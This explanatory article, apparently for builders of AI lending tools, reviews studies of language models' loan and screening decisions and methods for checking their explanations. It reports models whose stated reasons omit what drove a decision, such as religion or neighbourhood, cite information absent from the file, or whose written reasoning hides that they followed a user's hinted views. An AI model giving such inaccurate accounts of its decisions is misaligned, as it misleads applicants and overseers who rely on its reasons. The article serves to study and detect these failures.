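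In one loan file, a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version of the file, but in the other it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not mention religion in either case. Across 2,500 files, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Two other models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and five favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points.

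These findings are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. If religion changes only a few decisions in a hundred, an explanation that never mentions it will still predict most of the others. But a lender can't ignore even an influence that small when the law forbids basing decisions on religion.

Stated reasons can also refer to things that aren't in the file. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications. The versions differed only in the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and its relative income, which the researchers matched closely. The files contained no credit history, yet a model adapted for finance cited credit history in 53% of its refusals for majority-Black areas of Georgia, and in 46% when the same applicants appeared to live in mostly white areas.

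Another model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions about equally often. But it gave "Other" as a reason in 51% of refusals for majority-Hispanic areas of New York, compared with 8% for the matched white areas. A client who compared only refusal rates would have missed this difference, and "Other" gives an applicant little to dispute.

Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the disparity. Llama-3.1-8B refused applicants from minority areas 12.0 percentage points more often on average, and 14.1 points more often after the researchers told it to act as a fair-lending examiner. Agarwal and colleagues note that lenders would be more likely to use larger models, and that missing information such as credit scores may have made these models rely more on the neighbourhood.

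Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the reasoning a client reads may be incomplete. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights. The models answered questions on contested subjects after receiving hints about the user's views. When an answer followed the hint, the written reasoning included the decision to follow it less often if the hint came from a retrieved document than if it came from the user's message. The reasoning also included this decision less often if the model had to infer the user's views from raw emails or browsing history. Both patterns held for all 15 models. Judging a loan is a different task from adapting to a user's politics, but loan files consist largely of raw documents, so explanations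 of loan decisions may have similar omissions.

### Scores for words and passages

The builder can instead calculate how much each part of the file contributed to the answer. Occlusion, one of the methods in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), masks or replaces a word or passage and measures how the probability of the original answer changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive that probability is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. They need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models rarely provide.

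The builder also has to decide which units of text to score. Sarpong and Commey list word fragments, sentences and whole documents among the options, and the answer may be a single word or several paragraphs. A chart of word scores is hard for a client to use. A lender who knows that "adviser" scored 0.3 still can't tell whether the model would treat the next applicant with an adviser the same way.

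A language model's decisions are also difficult to explain because its own words become part of its input. Suppose the model writes, "The debt ratio is too high, so refuse." The words "too high" already make "refuse" very likely, so a chart explaining "refuse" would highlight them and seem to confirm the stated reason. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. In Nguyen's test on 120 questions, a model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%.

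Omitting the model's words from the chart but keeping them in its input does not fully solve this. The sentence about the adviser may have influenced the decision by leading the model to write "too high". The builder could ask for the decision before the reasons, or calculate scores for the whole response.

Attributions can at least help check a model's stated reasons. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) asked four small models whether each input in three financial datasets would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answers with SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, where guessing would give 33%. SHAP has its own weaknesses, so a mismatch doesn't prove which account is wrong. It also needs many model calls, about 440 to explain one loan with 21 inputs.

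The models were not very good at the task either. When comparing a randomly chosen repaid loan with a randomly chosen unpaid one from the loan data, they gave the repaid loan a higher chance of repayment 59% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do much better, but a fluent explanation wouldn't show whether they do.

### Checking the prose against the data

Few clients can read a chart of word scores, so builders may have a second language model describe it. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that does this and then checks the description. ELIA analyses OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, by scoring words, comparing the model's internal state with its typical state on known kinds of task, and tracing how signals pass between its layers. A larger model describes the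 results in prose and splits the description into separate claims. Software checks the numerical claims against the data, and the larger model judges the vaguer ones itself, under fixed rules.

| What the prose describes | Claims verified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Word scores: saliency (a gradient method) | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
| Word scores: integrated gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| Word scores: occlusion | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |
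| Comparison with known tasks, four features | 150 of 155 | 96.8% |
| Signals between layers, three features | 297 of 308 | 96.4% |

About one in nine claims about word scores failed the check, so a builder shouldn't send such text to a client unchecked. Eidt and Feldhus's results include 11 failures among the descriptions of signals between layers, although they write that these descriptions scored perfectly.

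A verified claim may still be wrong about the model. For example, ELIA verified a claim that one full stop in the prompt "strongly guided" the placement of another. It had confirmed only that both full stops had scores above a threshold, which doesn't show that one guided the other. ELIA can therefore detect when the text misreports a chart, but not when the chart itself is wrong about the model. In the lending example, it could verify that "debt ratio" had the highest score even if the adviser had caused the refusal.

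Eidt and Feldhus also tested ELIA on 18 computer science students. Even novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, but every participant had the generated explanations, so the result can't show how much the explanations helped.

### Running the edits

Edit tests measure the decision itself and need only query access. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated them for thousands of odd responses. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a short program's behavior in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs.

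None of the three tested tools that read a model's internal activity helped another AI predict the effect of such edits. A complete investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost about $1 to $2, so a builder who wants to know what an edit would do can test it directly.

The test needs a control for wording. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had small open models score CVs, then changed the wording or layout but not the qualifications. Depending on the model, this changed the result of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates. If rewording alone changes that many decisions, a builder who edits one fact and gets a new decision can't tell whether the fact caused it. The builder in the lending example also reworded the letter for this reason.

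Thirty runs on one file can reveal a large effect on that file, but not a shift of 3 or 4 points across all applicants. For that, the builder makes the same edit in many files and counts those that change. If b files get approval only with the sentence and c files only without it:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose that among 1,000 files, 30 get approval only with the sentence about the adviser and 70 only without it. Then z is −40/10 = −4, which would be very unlikely by chance, even though the approval rate differs by only 4 points.

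Changing one fact and keeping the rest fixed can miss the effects that fact has through others. In the CV data of *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations, gender affects an applicant's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. Changing the name and pronouns tests whether a model reacts to gender directly, but not whether it penalises career breaks that more women than men have taken.

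Edit tests cover only the facts somebody thought to change, which is their main weakness. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to suggest which facts to change, and their method found 85% of the biases they had secretly planted in one model. A real file can contain influences that nobody planted or suggested.

### What a builder can tell a client

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, treat a model's explanations as claims that somebody still has to verify, and builders should present them to clients in the same way. "The model refuses people because of their debts" is too strong if the only evidence is that the model wrote it. With invented figures, a builder could responsibly say something like this:

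> We tested this version of the model on 1,000 of your past applications. Raising the debt ratio by 10 points turned 14% of approvals into refusals. Removing any mention of debt advice changed 11% of decisions, and rewording letters without changing the facts changed 4%. We have not tested everything an applicant might write. The model's written reasons are drafts, and we check each one before you send it.

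The builder checks a draft reason by changing the cited fact and rerunning the file several times. If the refusals continue, the lender shouldn't send that reason, and a person should review the case. A correct reason would also fail this check if a second fact were enough to cause the refusal on its own, so the builder should also try changing the leading facts together.

The builder also has to compare the decisions with repayments, as with any other model, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model. American regulators' model guidance excludes generative AI, so banks can't rely on it for a standard here, but they still have to give applicants accurate reasons.

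For a decision as structured as a small loan, the builder could avoid much of this by using the language model only to find the number of missed payments and the debt ratio in the documents, then using the old formula to make the decision. Staff could check both numbers against the bank statements, and the formula would have no input for a sentence about a debt adviser.
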